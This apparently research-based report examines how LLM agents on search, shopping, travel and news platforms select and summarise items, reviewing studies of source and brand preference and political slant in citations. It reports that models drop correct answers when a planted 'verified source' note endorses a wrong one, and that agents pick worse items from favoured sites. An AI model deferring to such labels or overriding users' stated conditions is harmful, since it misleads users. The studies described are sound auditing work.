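# Risks of LLM agents that select and summarise information on online platforms

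## How does an LLM agent turn a platform's data into what a user sees?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. An LLM agent is an LLM that can run searches or call other software and act on the results. Since about 2024, search engines, shops, travel sites and news services have placed LLM agents between their databases and their users. A user types a request in ordinary words, and the agent searches the platform's data and returns a short answer with a few results attached. On these platforms, the agent is now the information interface, which is the layer through which users see the platform's data.

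An item is one thing the agent retrieves, such as a hotel, a product listing or a news article. Its source is the seller, site or outlet it comes from, and the operator is the company that runs the agent. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as filtering, prioritising and summarising items before the user sees them. Because the user's attention is limited, giving some items prominence keeps others out of view.

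### Where these interfaces are in use

Search has the largest audience. Google puts an AI-written answer, the AI Overview, at the top of some results pages, and in July 2025 it estimated that more than 2 billion people see them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the number has grown since. Google's chief executive said AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had more than 1 billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The company had just merged AI Mode and AI Overviews into a single search experience. The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the results of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

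Amazon's shopping assistant, called Rufus until May 2026 and now Alexa for Shopping, had over 300 million customers in 2025, by Amazon's count. On its call for the second quarter of 2026, the company put the figure at more than 350 million over twelve months, according to Customer Experience Dive (2026). This is a yearly count, so it is not directly comparable with Google's monthly ones. Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, has an AI search that serves hundreds of millions of people a month, according to *LEAPS*, a paper by its engineers Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026). Its rival JD.com also has an AI search.

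Khan and colleagues name Booking.com for travel, the Financial Times for news and Meta for social media, but give no user numbers. YouTube has Ask YouTube, which answers questions about a video. Pichai says more than 140 million people used it in June 2026. All these figures come from the operators. They count the people who encountered the interface at least once in a period, but are a poor measure of how heavily anyone relies on it.

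### From request to answer

A traveller asks a booking site's assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon for two nights in May, under €150 a night. This example is invented, but each step in it matches one in a system that its builders or outside researchers have described. Operators arrange the steps differently, and some use one model for several of them.

The operator's software first determines whether the model will answer. Google's *AI features and your website* describes AI Overviews as meant for searches where they add something to the ordinary results. Google also withholds them on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but Xu and colleagues point out that it publishes neither the criteria nor the thresholds. In their sample of trending searches from spring 2026, 13.7% produced an AI Overview. Cost and speed also affect whether a model is used. *Probe-then-Plan* (2026)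 describes JD.com's system, in which simple searches skip the planning model and the slowest complex ones spend up to 700 milliseconds in it. The Lisbon request carries several conditions, so it goes to the model. The traveller can't control this choice and may not know it was made.

Next, the model turns the request into one or more searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, for which the model might search separately for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. The longer the request, the more details these searches can leave out, and requests are getting longer. AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to a figure from Pichai cited in Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

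On Taobao, a strict search often returns nothing, because one unmatched attribute is enough to exclude a product. The platform's engineers therefore train their model to relax the conditions that matter less. For example, in a request for a "quiet portable air conditioner", the model keeps the product type but treats "quiet" as optional because sellers label it inconsistently. To find out which words are safe to drop, the engineers split each training request into a product and its attributes and run combinations of the attributes through the search engine. They measure what share of each combination's results fits the original request, then train the model on the four best combinations.

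Treated the same way, the Lisbon search would keep the city, dates and price but drop the request for quiet. The search can also include things the traveller never typed. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that ChatGPT's searches include brand names it knows from training, so here it could add the name of a hotel chain. The shopping assistant in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) builds its query from the conversation, the pages the shopper has visited, the contents of the cart and past orders. It also has a separate mode for finding additional or more expensive products to sell.

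In the next step, retrieval, the system fetches stored documents that match a search and adds them to the model's input, so that the model writes from those documents as well as from its training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Many systems match by meaning. They convert the query and every document into long lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

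In web search, whether a page is cited seems to depend more on retrieval than on anything its publisher does to it. Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, then replayed the questions in a way that exposed the searches and the retrieved pages. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, while the properties of the page itself explained 2.8%. The study used small, cheap models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave somewhat differently. Publishers do control whether their pages are eligible. For Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index and able to appear with a text snippet, and its site must be included through a setting in Google's tool for site owners.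 Shops can also supply product data directly.

The search returns ten Lisbon hotels. It misses a guesthouse on a quiet back street because the description covers the tiles and breakfast without mentioning the quiet. Later steps cannot add the guesthouse back.

Filtering removes items that do not fit the request. Taobao's filter is a second model, which gives each product a yes or no and a one-line reason. It uses the text in product pictures, selected reviews, price, recent sales, the shop's reputation and some facts about the user, such as location. Recent sales and reputation are odd evidence for whether a product fits a request, and they probably help established sellers. When the filter removes much of the first page, the system adds the next page of results, so the user still sees a full screen.

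The filter's idea of a good match comes from people, by a route close to preference training. In preference training, developers take a model that can already write and adjust it with human judgements: raters compare or grade its outputs, and further training makes outputs like the favoured ones more likely. At Taobao about ten annotators, working from one guideline, labelled some 800,000 pairs of request and product. The filter learned to reproduce their labels. Its verdicts then supplied the score for training the model that writes the searches:

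R = (distinct relevant products found) / (search results allowed, here 100)

In a check on 5,000 pairs, the filter agreed with trained annotators about 95% of the time. This high agreement also means that one guideline, applied by about ten people, determines what counts as relevant for hundreds of millions of shoppers.

The filter checks the ten hotels against the original request, so "quiet" becomes a criterion again. It removes two hotels that exceed €150 once the city tax is added, and two more because reviewers complained about a bar next door. It removes the second pair even if the bar closed last year.

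Six hotels are left to rank, and the operator chooses the ranking criteria. The assistant in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* reorders its top 50 candidates with a model trained on clicks, which favours whatever people clicked on before. JD.com judged its planner in a live trial by the share of users who bought something, which rose 0.89%, and by the total value of sales, which rose 0.57%. Neither figure measures whether shoppers missed a better product. The ranking need not come from a language model. *Cleo* (2026) presents a shopping chatbot in which the LLM extracts the user's requirements and writes the replies, while a separate program orders the products by a fixed rule that an outsider can inspect. In the Lisbon case, only the top three hotels go forward.

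The model now writes its answer, under instructions the traveller does not see. Every conversation with such a product starts with a system prompt, a hard-coded text setting out what kind of answer the model should give and what it should avoid (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*). A booking site might use this prompt to instruct the model to recommend one hotel, keep to 60 words and mention free cancellation. The site might also instruct it to favour hotels that pay for promotion.

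The model's developer also influences what the user sees, through training. Khan and colleagues compared two models that shared a base but were trained differently afterwards, and found markedly different preferences among sources. An operator that buys a model from another company therefore also gets preferences that it did not choose and may not have measured. Amazon, for example, runs its shopping assistant on a mixture of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, its own Nova models and a custom model.

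In its answer about Lisbon, the agent lists one hotel first and writes that guests praise its quiet rooms, though perhaps only three guests out of forty did. A summary has to leave things out, and the reader cannot tell from this sentence how much evidence supports the claim.

In the last step, the operator decides how many cards or links to display, in what order and how prominently. Practice varies widely. In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) found from spring 2025 logs that Perplexity's search models visited about ten relevant websites per question and credited three or four.

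### The seven hotels that disappeared

The traveller sees three hotel cards, with one marked as the best choice. The agent started with ten hotels, then removed four when filtering and three when ranking, but the screen doesn't show the removed hotels or how many there were at the start. The recommended hotel may well be the best of the ten, but the traveller has no way to tell.

The traveller would find this hard to check. An ordinary search on the same site has its own ranking and may return a different set. On the open web, Chen and Koudas found that the AI engines' own searches almost never returned the pages that Google or Bing return, even for Google's Gemini. Asking again does not settle it either, because the engines write new searches for every answer. Researchers with access to the logs face a milder form of the same problem. Strauss and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's logs probably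 listed only the pages that ended up in the answer, so the lack of a gap between pages read and pages cited in those logs is little evidence that the model cited everything it read.

### How this differs from older systems

A ranked list of links also favours some items over others, sometimes heavily. But the lower-ranked hotels stay on the page, so the traveller can scroll down, open the seventh one and disagree with the order. Xu and colleagues say that the search engine chose what to surface and left the user to decide what to read and whom to trust. An agent takes over much of the user's decision about what to read and whom to trust.

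A conventional recommender system suggests items without a request from the user. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the platform keeps an ordered record of what a user clicked, viewed or bought, and a model uses it to predict the next item. Such a system might put Lisbon hotels on a traveller's home page because they booked Porto last year. It gives no reason for its pick, whereas the agent gives one in fluent prose, which can persuade the user. The distinction between the two is becoming less clear, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes a connection to recommender engines in its definition of a shopping assistant, so the items the assistant retrieves may already reflect the shopper's past behaviour.

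A chatbot that answers from memory relies on patterns in its training text. It can name hotels in Lisbon, but it can't look up May prices or free rooms, and it can invent a hotel. The same product may sometimes search and sometimes answer from memory, without making the difference obvious. Strauss and colleagues found that 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o involved no recorded web search, although search was on. Those models are now old, but in Chen and Koudas's 2026 data, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands had no supporting page, so answers that look like search results still include material from memory.

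### Whose interests are at stake

The traveller wants a quiet room for under €150, but the booking site wants to make a sale, preferably a large one. Amazon's chief executive told investors that American customers who use its assistant spend 40% more per order than those who do not, according to Customer Experience Dive. This does not show that the assistant causes the extra spending, since keen shoppers may use it more, but it does show that Amazon tracks how much the assistant's users spend.

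Advertisers will pay for a place in the answer. A sponsored item is one that someone has paid the operator to promote. According to Rijo, Pichai described Google's approach to AI in Search as building the experience first, with "monetization" to follow.

Each hotel wants to be one of the three shown. Han and colleagues treat exposure as a scarce budget, in which a slot given to one seller is lost to another. An answer with three cards has a much smaller budget than a page with fifty links. Publishers also worry about losing visits, because they supply the text but depend on visits for income. Sadeddine and colleagues argue that publishers tolerated search engines copying their pages into an index because the engines sent readers back. Readers who are satisfied with a summary do not visit the publisher's page.

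The traveller's and the operator's interests often agree, since a traveller who sleeps well will book again. They conflict when, for example, two hotels are almost equally good but one is slightly quieter and the other pays the site a higher commission. The operator can favour the higher-commission hotel at any step from the search query to the order of the cards. Whichever step it uses, the traveller would see three hotels and a confident sentence about one of them.

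## Do agents favour some sources when the items are equally good?

An operator can instruct its agent to favour certain hotels, but an agent may also favour some sources without being asked. A source preference is a tendency to select items from one source over equally good items from another. For example, an agent might keep recommending rooms from Booking.com over equally suitable rooms from Expedia.

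It is hard to prove that an agent favours a source, because the sources it often picks may have better items, or their items may appear higher in the search results. Some researchers address this by writing the items themselves and changing only the name attached to them. Others start from real search results and compare only the items that fit the request equally well.

### Identical content under different names

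Khan and colleagues gave twelve models pairs of items with the same content but different source names. For news, a language model wrote two articles about each event. For research, ChatGPT reworded the title and abstract of a real paper twice, so that no model had to choose between human and machine writing. For shopping, the two offers had the same product name, price and description, and only the shop differed. The sources were well-known news outlets, ten leading journals or conferences in each of five fields, and 70 online shops.

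A model without preferences would choose each source about half the time. The larger models clearly favoured some sources, while the smallest had weak preferences or none. Where preferences were strong, different models ranked the sources in much the same order. Khan and colleagues suspect this comes from the web text that all the models learned from, but did not test the cause.

The researchers also questioned the models directly. They showed the models two names with no content and asked which outlet had higher journalistic standards, or which shop was more reliable. To compare the two methods, they calculated the percentage of comparisons each source won and measured the spread of those percentages as a standard deviation. A spread of zero means that every source won equally often. A strict ranking, in which the higher source always wins, would give a spread of about 29.

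GPT-4.1 Mini had a spread of 28 when asked about shops directly and 18 when it chose between products. For Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, the figures were 29 and 0.4. Ministral's answers about shops suggested a strong bias that was almost absent from its product choices. The match between stated and actual rankings varied widely across the twelve models. Khan and colleagues conclude that an audit has to resemble the real use of the model.

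However, a low spread does not prove that a model is fair. A model that always picks the first item on the page would also score zero if each source came first equally often. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 0.00 on shops, which looks more like a fixed habit than even-handed judgement.

The wording of the task also matters. The shopping prompt asked for the more suitable product "based on overall quality and reliability". When two offers differ only in the shop, a careful human buyer would choose the shop they trusted. The preference is harder to justify for news articles and abstracts, because the model was given the text it was supposed to assess.

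### Context, handles and credentials

The models' preference for a source depends on whether the item falls within the source's speciality, not just on how famous the source is. When Khan and colleagues asked for papers for a university seminar, the models chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) 96% of the time if the paper was about health, but 19% of the time if it was about computer vision. Similarly, the electronics chain BestBuy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries.

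The agents do not always recognise which sources suit a field. For papers in computational linguistics, they ranked the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* above a specialist conference on machine translation. The general science journal PNAS did well in every field, which may reflect its prestige more than its fit.

A source can also be identified by its name, web address or social media handles, and the models mostly treated these alike when they looked alike. But GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the address of its X page. A figure near 50% means almost no advantage. The model still favoured the outlet when shown the address of its own website. Khan and colleagues point out that the same weakness could help impostors, since an agent that relies on how a name looks may trust an imitation.

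In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the names with credentials. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which is the largest number h such that h articles from the past five years have at least h citations each. Their preferences on follower counts and age were inconsistent. GPT-4.1 Mini tended to prefer news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more followers when it chose between articles. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether it was given in years or as a founding year. An operator that displays credentials to help unknown sources therefore can't assume that the model will weigh those credentials sensibly.

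### Matching items in real searches

In real searches, each site has its own listings, and a preference that decides between identical items might disappear when the items differ. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, therefore let agents search the live web. They used 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for scholarly papers. They created 572 of the accommodation requests by changing the location in some of the original 214.

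For each request, the agent wrote a search query and received up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It could not open the pages. It then selected any number of results to show the user, or searched again. The researchers treated the website in the address as the source, so a hotel page on Booking.com counted as an item from Booking.com.

To find equally good items, the researchers divided every request into separate requirements. Another language model then judged which requirements each result satisfied, using only the title and extract with the source names removed. In a sample of these judgements, the model agreed with human annotators on 85% to 89% of requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

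Two results form a matched pair if they come from different sources and satisfy exactly the same requirements. Suppose a shopper wants a washable wool rug under $200. An Amazon listing and a Walmart listing that both show a washable rug at $150, without mentioning wool, make a matched pair. An eBay listing for a washable wool rug with no price also meets two of the three requirements, but not the same two, so the researchers would not pair it with either.

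The test must also control for position, because a model may favour items near the top. Song and colleagues showed each list repeatedly, each time moving every item down one place and the last item to the front. A list of nine results took nine runs, so each result appeared once in each place. They then compared the Amazon rug when it was third with the Walmart rug when it was third, and did the same for every other place. Amazon won a comparison if the agent selected only the Amazon rug, and the comparison was a tie if the agent selected both or neither.

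### How the preference score works

Win counts alone are not enough to compare sources, because sources face different competitors. A shop whose listings mostly compete with Pinterest pages will win more often than one that competes with Amazon. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each source a rating based on the results of paired contests, much like chess ratings. The gap between two sources' ratings determines how likely each is to win. An extension of the model allows for ties.

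Let b be the rating of a source, on a scale where the average source has a rating of 0. Let v be a number that sets how common ties are, which the researchers estimated separately for each agent and type of search. When the source meets an average one, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportion exp(b) to 1 to v·exp(b/2). The preference score, tau, is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss:

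tau = (exp(b) − 1) / (exp(b) + 1 + v·exp(b/2))

If b = 0.4 and v = 2, then exp(0.4) is about 1.49 and exp(0.2) about 1.22, so the top of the fraction is 0.49 and the bottom is 1.49 + 1 + 2.44, or 4.93. The score is 0.10. The source wins about 30% of its comparisons, loses 20% and ties the rest, so the agent selects its items 10 percentage points more often than equally good items from an average source. With v = 10, the same rating would give a gap of only about 3 points, because most comparisons would end in a tie.

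The researchers then repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the requests. They labelled a source preferred or avoided only if its rating was reliably above or below the average. Otherwise they labelled it neutral, meaning that the evidence was too weak to show a preference either way. Most sources got this label, including 88 of the 110 websites with enough data for a rating for GPT-5.4 Nano in shopping.

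### Which sources gain and which lose

All twelve agents preferred some sources and avoided others in each type of search. Song and colleagues looked most closely at the four most common sources in each type, which together supplied about a quarter of the results. In 110 of the 144 combinations of agent and source, the agent either preferred or avoided the source. The median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the twelve agents for some of the most common sources.

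| Type of search | Source | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Products | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Products | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Products | Target | 0 | +12 |
| Products | Pinterest | −45 | −12 |
| Accommodation | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Accommodation | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Accommodation | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Papers | ACL Anthology | +16 | +47 |
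| Papers | arXiv | +16 | +34 |
| Papers | Medium | −26 | −5 |

The agents largely agreed with each other. For ten of the twelve most common sources, no agent preferred a site that another avoided. The exceptions were Amazon and eBay, which GPT-5.4 Nano avoided and at least one other agent preferred. Khan and colleagues also found agreement between rankings when they tested older models on artificial pairs. A seller that loses out with one agent will therefore probably lose out with others too, and switching to a different company's agent may not help the user much.

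Much of the avoidance looks sensible. Most agents avoided five of the twenty most common sources in product searches: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram. None of these is mainly a shop. A Facebook post about a washable rug at the right price can meet the same requirements as a Walmart listing, but the shopper may not be able to buy the rug there. Similarly, someone who asks for a scholarly paper has reason to prefer arXiv, where researchers post their papers, or the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, over a blog post on Medium.

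That explanation does not account for preferences between sites of the same kind. All twelve agents preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. A user who wants a room has no obvious reason to prefer either site when both listings meet the same conditions.

The agents were GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, two Llama 4 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B and three Qwen models. Most of these are smaller, cheaper or older than their makers' best models, and the models in Khan and colleagues' study were weaker still. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026 or any version of Claude, although Amazon's shopping assistant runs partly on a Claude model. Stronger models may also have the problem, since the newer models in the Qwen and Llama families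 had stronger preferences than the older ones, though two families are weak evidence for a trend.

### When the worse item wins

A preference between equally good items does the user little harm. To test whether it could also lead the agent to pick a worse item, Song and colleagues paired results that met the same requirements, except for one extra requirement that only one of them met. Among the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two, they measured how often it chose the result that met fewer requirements, which they call an inversion.

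When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the median inversion rate was 68%. In about two out of three such cases, the user would see the item that met fewer of their conditions. The rate was 19% when both sources were neutral, which is roughly how often the agents choose the worse item when the source does not influence them. When the better item came from the preferred source, the rate fell to 2%.

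When the preferred source had the worse item, the rates varied between agents from 48% to 97%. The 97% comes from only 39 comparisons, but most of the figures come from hundreds or thousands. A bad reputation seems to matter more than a good one. In every type of search, most agents made more inversions when an avoided source had the better item than when a preferred source had the worse one, with the other item coming from a neutral source in both cases.

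The 68% covers only pairs with one preferred and one avoided source, and excludes cases where the agent selected both items or neither. It does not mean that users get a worse item in two thirds of all searches. Many of the avoided sources are social media sites, so some of the agent's choices may have spared the user a useless link.

The judging model had instructions not to assume anything that the title and extract left out, so an item could count as "worse" merely because its extract did not mention a requirement. An agent that selects a Walmart rug with no stated material may be assuming that the rug is wool, and it may often be right. However, agents make similar assumptions about neutral sources, and there the rate was only 19%. The agents are evidently much more willing to make these assumptions for some sites than for others.

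### Hiding and swapping the names

Matching ensures that a source doesn't score well merely because its items satisfy more requirements, appear higher on the page or face weak competition. But two matched listings can still differ in wording, customer ratings, how far their prices fall below the limit or the kind of page they come from. The judging model also makes mistakes. So the matched comparisons show that agents favour items from certain sources, but they don't show that the source's name is the reason.

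Song and colleagues therefore removed the web addresses from the same lists of results and replaced every mention of the source in the text with "the website". They tested eleven of the agents this way, leaving out Gemini because of its cost. When they restored the names and addresses, the average score of preferred sources rose by 5.8 points and that of avoided sources fell by 5.9. In nine of the eleven agents, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

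Hiding the names weakened the preferences but did not remove them. The typical scores for the most common sources were +15 and −18, so the names may well explain less than half of the gap. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different groups of sources. Some of the rest probably comes from real differences between the items, and some may come from agents recognising a source by its style. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) removed all the names from product pages and asked models to guess the brand. The models were right 38% of the time.

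Song and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They paired each item from a preferred source with a matched item from an avoided one, removed the source names from the text and showed only a web address to identify the source. They then swapped the two addresses, changing nothing else. Each agent saw every pair with both address assignments and in both orders, and had to choose one item each time.

In product searches, GPT-5.6 Luna selected the same items 63% of the time under a preferred address and 37% under an avoided one. Llama 4 Maverick showed the largest difference, at 82% and 18%. All twelve agents selected items more often under preferred addresses in all three types of search, and the difference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 cases. It was smaller for accommodation and papers (3 to 24 percentage points) than for products (19 to 65).

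The name therefore affects the choice by itself. The size of the effect in daily use is less certain, because this test forced a choice between two items that fitted equally well, and an agent allowed to show both would often do so.

### Known and unknown brands

Agents may also favour a product because of the company behind it. Monaco and colleagues took 24 shopping and travel questions from the Italian market and gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, five real product pages to rank for each. They tested one page with its real brand and product names and again with invented ones, keeping every other word the same. Its average rank was 3.21 with the real names and 3.65 with the invented ones, or 0.44 places lower. All four models ranked the real brand higher.

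When the researchers put another company's name on the page, together with an invented product, a famous brand had no statistically significant advantage over a lesser-known one. The lesser-known brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one. The penalty seems to fall mainly on names that were not in the model's training data, which would include the name of any company founded after the model was trained.

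*Incumbent Advantage (2026)* reports a much starker result for skincare. A model chose between one real brand and nine invented ones, all with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. If the model had ignored names, each brand would have received about 10% of the recommendations, but the real brand had what the paper calls a complete monopoly. This result probably differs from the 0.44 places because Monaco and colleagues' pages varied in content, which gave the models other grounds for choosing, while the skincare products differed only in name.

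### When is a source preference reasonable?

A source's reputation can provide real information that a short extract leaves out. A medical journal checks papers before it publishes them, for example, and a large shop may have a better returns policy than a small one. Monaco and colleagues accept that established brands often have quality control and satisfied customers, so the average buyer may expect an agent to recommend them. The NEJM result also counts in the agents' favour, because preferring a journal for its expertise is more useful than preferring it for its fame.

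Song and colleagues found some support for this view in their own data. They compared the average share of requirements that each source's items satisfied with the source's preference score. Among the 20 most common sources for each agent, the correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for papers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. So the agents tend to prefer sites that serve users better on average. However, the measure depends on what the extracts mention, so a site with fuller extracts would score higher.

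A source's average accuracy is a good guide only when the agent knows little about the item itself. Suppose a user wants a wool rug, and 95% of listings on site A are accurate, compared with 80% on site B (invented figures). If both rugs are listed as meeting all the user's requirements, A is the better choice. If the rug on A is listed as not wool, B is better, because its rug has an 80% chance of being right and A's has none. If A's listing omits the material, A is better only if more than about 84% of such rugs are wool. An agent that picks A in every case is using the site's reputation as a substitute for reading the listing. The 68% inversion rate suggests that this happens, but it can't show how often, because the study did not check whether items met the conditions their listings left out.

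*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the agents weigh credibility carefully. The researchers studied how models resolve conflicts between retrieved documents, using invented sources so that the reputations of real outlets could not affect the results. The models preferred some types of source to others, but these preferences reversed when a less credible source simply repeated its claim. Repetition alone would not sway a reader who had good reasons for trusting the other source.

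Models can also defer to a source over their own correct answers. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took questions that models had answered correctly and added a note in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, this turned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Anyone can write the words "verified source", so a model this sensitive to the label is easy to mislead.

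Academics have long argued about prestige in peer review, because human reviewers favour it too. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for people from top-ranked institutions. The trial doesn't show whether the reviewers who knew the names were biased or well informed. In their own experiment, Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini the same ten papers under different affiliations. Papers attributed to two less prestigious universities got lower quality scores than the same papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford, but only by about 1% or less. The model was small and old by 2026 standards, and all ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal.

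Small differences can still add up. *Need or Reputation? (2026)* describes how early recognition brings researchers more credit and funding later, whatever the merit of their work. When people treat a journal's rank as proof of credibility, scholars it unfairly excluded lose the chance to be heard as well as the publication. The same can happen to a new shop or guesthouse. If agents rarely select it, fewer people buy from it or write about it, and later models will have less text to learn its name from.

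Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, and the answer probably depends on the case. A preference seems defensible when it breaks a tie, or when the source indicates something the user cares about that the listing leaves out, such as whether a paper has passed peer review. It is much harder to defend when it overrides a condition the user stated. The traveller who asked for a quiet room in Lisbon would probably want to know if the agent had chosen a noisier one because it was on a familiar booking site.

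## Does the agents' choice of news outlets carry a political slant?

Many news outlets lean to the left or the right, so an agent that prefers some outlets may also favour one political side. In experiments with American news, language models have tended to favour left-leaning and centrist outlets, mostly because of the outlet's name rather than the article's text. It is hard to tell whether this is a political bias or a preference for outlets with a good reputation.

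### Real articles under swapped names

AllSides is an American website that shows how outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right cover the same event. Khan and colleagues collected 3,855 events from it, with one article from each of the three groups per event. They told the models to act as an experienced news editor and choose the article that best met journalistic standards. They also varied the order of the articles so that an article's place in the list could not decide the choice.

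Each model did this under six conditions. The researchers first hid the outlets' names, then showed them, then showed them with an instruction to ignore any preconceptions about the outlets. In the other three, they swapped the names between articles, so that, for example, the left-leaning outlet's article appeared under the right-leaning outlet's name and vice versa.

Swapping the outlet names on articles separates a preference for the outlet from a preference for the content. Suppose a model picks the left-leaning outlet's article 50% of the time and the right-leaning outlet's article 10% of the time (invented figures). If the model responds only to the text, these rates stay the same after the swap. If it responds only to the name, it now picks the right-leaning outlet's article 50% of the time, because that article carries the left-leaning outlet's name.

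Outlet names noticeably affected the larger models' choices. These models chose right-leaning articles less often even when the names were hidden, and showing the names widened the gap. They did select right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models treated left, centre and right more equally. Instructing the models to ignore preconceptions had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for the left and centre. Khan and colleagues conclude that outlet preferences play the dominant role, and that accounting for them substantially changes what one would infer about a model's politics.

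Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, used a task closer to what a search assistant does. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events of 2024, each with a short left-leaning passage and a short right-leaning one, and asked for an answer with citations. They then calculated a citation preference index:

index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

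All five models cited left-leaning outlets modestly more often than right-leaning ones. The index of this lean was 5.0% for the smaller of two Qwen models, 9.2% for GPT-4o and 10.6% for the larger Qwen model. At 10.6%, about 55 of every 100 citations went to left-leaning outlets and 45 to right-leaning ones.

Removing the names reduced the index almost to zero, and swapping them nearly reversed it. The index fell by about the same amount between true names and no names as between no names and swapped names. This is consistent with adding the effect of the content, c, to the effect of the names, n, which gives c + n with the true names, c without names and c − n with swapped names. Since c was small, most of the lean came from the names.

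GPT-4o correctly identified whether a passage came from the left or the right 64% of the time from its text (guessing would give 50%) and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name. Six conventional retrieval programs had indexes between −2.8% and +1.6% on the same articles. The lean therefore appeared when the language model chose what to cite.

### What agents cite in live searches

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the articles, but on the live web the agent writes its own searches and depends on what they return. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 24,000 conversations between users and search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in spring 2025. About 9% of the 366,087 citations went to news outlets. Yang rated each outlet by who shared its links on Twitter, on a scale from −1 for registered Democrats to +1 for registered Republicans.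 Outlets below −0.33 counted as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning.

| Models from | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | High-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Most of the remaining news citations went to centrist outlets. The imbalance between left and right remained after Yang controlled for the question's topic and purpose and the user's country. However, most of the questions were not about politics. When users compared two answers, the cited outlets' political leaning had no significant effect on which answer they preferred.

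Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, compared GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with the news aggregator Google News. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked the models for the latest news on 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs. Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o Mini. Gemini's difference from Google News was not statistically significant.

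Minici and colleagues measured slant with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which run from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). GPT-4o Mini and Claude showed outlets further to the right than Google News did, while Gemini showed outlets slightly further to the left. Describing the reader as rich or poor, male or female, young or old, or left- or right-wing made no significant difference.

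Newer models differ widely in what they cite. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election. Most pairs of models had fewer than 10% of their sources in common. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site and mostly cited news, along with Wikipedia and polls. A count of left- and right-leaning news outlets would therefore cover a much smaller share of GPT's citations than of Claude's.

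Among news outlets, GPT used the Associated Press most, Claude used Yahoo, Gemini used PBS and Grok used the *New York Times*. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is an ally of President Trump, so an owner's politics do not reliably predict which newspapers a model cites.

### The choice of baseline

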